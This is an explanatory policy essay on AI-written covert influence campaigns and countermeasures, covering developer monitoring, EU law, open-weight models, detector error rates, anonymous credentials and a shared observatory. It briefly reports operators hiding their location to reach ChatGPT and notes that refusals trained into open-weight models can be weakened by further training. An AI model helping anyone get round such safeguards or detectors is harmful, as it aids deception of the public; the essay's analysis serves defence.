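AI developers can read the instructions behind a covert campaign as well as its output. The people behind the data-centre posts asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, to write English comments in the voices of invented Americans. Someone who saw only the posts on X would have had much less evidence that they were foreign propaganda. A developer can also ban an operator before most of the posts appear, and a published threat report helps platforms and journalists find the rest of the network.

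Banned operators can open new accounts or switch to another company's model. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, but the operators had already got around this by hiding their location. Developers see only the part of an operation that uses their own models. For example, some accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked data. OpenAI linked them to the "Tech and Tariffs" network because they kept amplifying its posts, but none appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models.

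Monitoring also reduces ordinary users' privacy, because a company that searches for covert operators has to scan everyone's conversations. The company decides which cases to publish, and outsiders can't tell whether it has left out any that would embarrass an important customer or a friendly government.

No law appears to require AI developers to look for influence operations or publish what they find. The closest is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess. But the Act defines serious incidents as events such as deaths, major property damage or violations of fundamental rights, so a network of fake accounts with few readers would be unlikely to qualify.

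Developers also can't monitor open-weight models that people run on their own computers. They have no accounts to close or conversation logs to read, and they can't take back copies. Before release, they can train a model to refuse certain requests, but others can weaken those refusals with further training. An operator doesn't need the most advanced model, as the *Science* experiments showed with a small open-weight one.

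A legal duty to monitor would therefore mainly affect operators who want the best models or lack the skill to run their own. It could also push more of them towards open-weight models. Restricting new open-weight releases would burden the researchers and businesses that use these models legitimately, and it wouldn't affect copies people already have. Operators who run their own models still need accounts or phone numbers, so platforms and carriers can act against them even when developers can't.

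### Continuous detection with public audits

Schroeder and colleagues propose several measures to make covert networks more expensive to run and easier to discover, though they don't expect any to be foolproof. Platforms would scan continuously for coordination, and outsiders would audit the results. The detectors would check whether accounts are authentic and independent, so nobody would have to decide which opinions are true.

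Even an accurate detector can flag many innocent people. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts and covert operators control 1% of them. A detector that catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones would flag 900,000 fakes and 990,000 real people. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of genuine accounts, about one flagged account in ten would still belong to a real person.

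When a platform flags an account as a possible bot, it should look more closely before removing it. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict an account and to let users appeal. Schroeder and colleagues also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. Disclosing a flag before the review could harm innocent people, because others might go on treating them as bots after the mistake is corrected.

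Detection mistakes may not affect everyone equally. A detector could wrongly flag people who use AI to write in a second language, although Schroeder and colleagues think this help could benefit civic life if it is openly disclosed. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* considers how a shortage of training data in African languages could affect defences in Africa. It also describes how digital influence in Ethiopia can become part of the state's efforts to manage political narratives. A government that does this could use a detection system against its critics.

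Public audits would make such abuse harder to hide. They should report how often a detector makes mistakes, but not its exact rules, which would help operators evade it. Auditors could measure how many accounts it misses by planting some of their own, as NATO's researchers did with fake engagement. Schroeder and colleagues suggest removing platforms that don't comply from app stores or advertising markets. That would give a large company a strong incentive to comply, but a small forum might lose its app because it can't afford continuous monitoring.

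They also propose optional "AI shields" that label suspicious posts or let users hide them. Labeling or hiding posts is less drastic than removing them, though an operator could have its personas report genuine opponents as fake. They consider automated counter-messages the riskiest of their ideas, because a government could use them to promote itself.

### Verification without names

Stronger checks on who opens an account would hinder operators who need thousands of personas. Schroeder and colleagues want people to still be able to post anonymously after proving that they are human. In one possible design, a trusted body such as a bank checks a person once and issues a cryptographic credential. The person's phone then proves to a platform that it holds a valid credential nobody has used there before, without revealing whose it is.

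An operator with 10,000 personas would need 10,000 credentials. If people lent theirs for $10 each, that would cost $100,000, a serious expense for a small group but not for a government. Criminal syndicates could also use the credentials of the workers they hold captive. And a credential proves only that a person opened the account, so an AI could still write all the posts.

Compulsory checks would exclude some genuine users. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers would also have to trust that nobody could link their credential to their posts. UKE, the Polish communications regulator, points out in its notice *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms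 to verify users. An optional badge would protect anonymity better, but readers might ignore people without one.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest small subscription fees. At $1 a month per account, 10,000 personas would cost $10,000 a month. But most online payment methods reveal the payer's name, and the X case shows that a badge anyone can buy may make false accounts look more trustworthy.

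### Less money for fake engagement

Platforms have a financial reason to tolerate fake accounts, because the extra activity inflates the figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms stop paying for content that covert networks spread, give artificial likes less weight in rankings and revenue-sharing, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. They also want the rules to cover political parties and officeholders, who may be reluctant to pass laws against methods that help them.

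Discounting suspicious likes threatens anonymity less than verification does, since the platform doesn't need to know anyone's name. A mistake is also easier to undo than a mistaken ban. However, users may never find out that the platform has made their posts less visible, so it needs to notify them to give them a chance to appeal.

The measure would work best against companies that impress their clients with inflated numbers. It would have less effect on governments that spread propaganda, because they don't need advertising revenue, although their posts would also rank lower. It would barely affect scammers and campaign agents who talk to people privately.

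### A shared observatory

Platforms, carriers and AI developers each see a different part of an operation. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to combine evidence from all three with reports from journalists, civil society groups and whistleblowers. In an earlier version of the proposal, the United Nations would back a single observatory that ranked incidents by likely harm. In the later version, a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions would standardise evidence and publish verified reports. The network would not impose penalties, but regulators could use its reports in their own cases.

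A network is harder for one government to control, but it may be slower and struggle to find steady funding. Companies would have to share enough information to connect a set of prompts with a set of accounts. If they shared complete conversations, the observatory would become a surveillance risk. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour narrowly defined data and secure environments where approved researchers can work without taking the data away.

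Article 40 of the Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a way to access large platforms' internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. It doesn't cover AI developers' conversation logs or American carriers' records. The records that could show whether a covert network changed anyone's behaviour might also, if leaked, endanger the people the network contacted.
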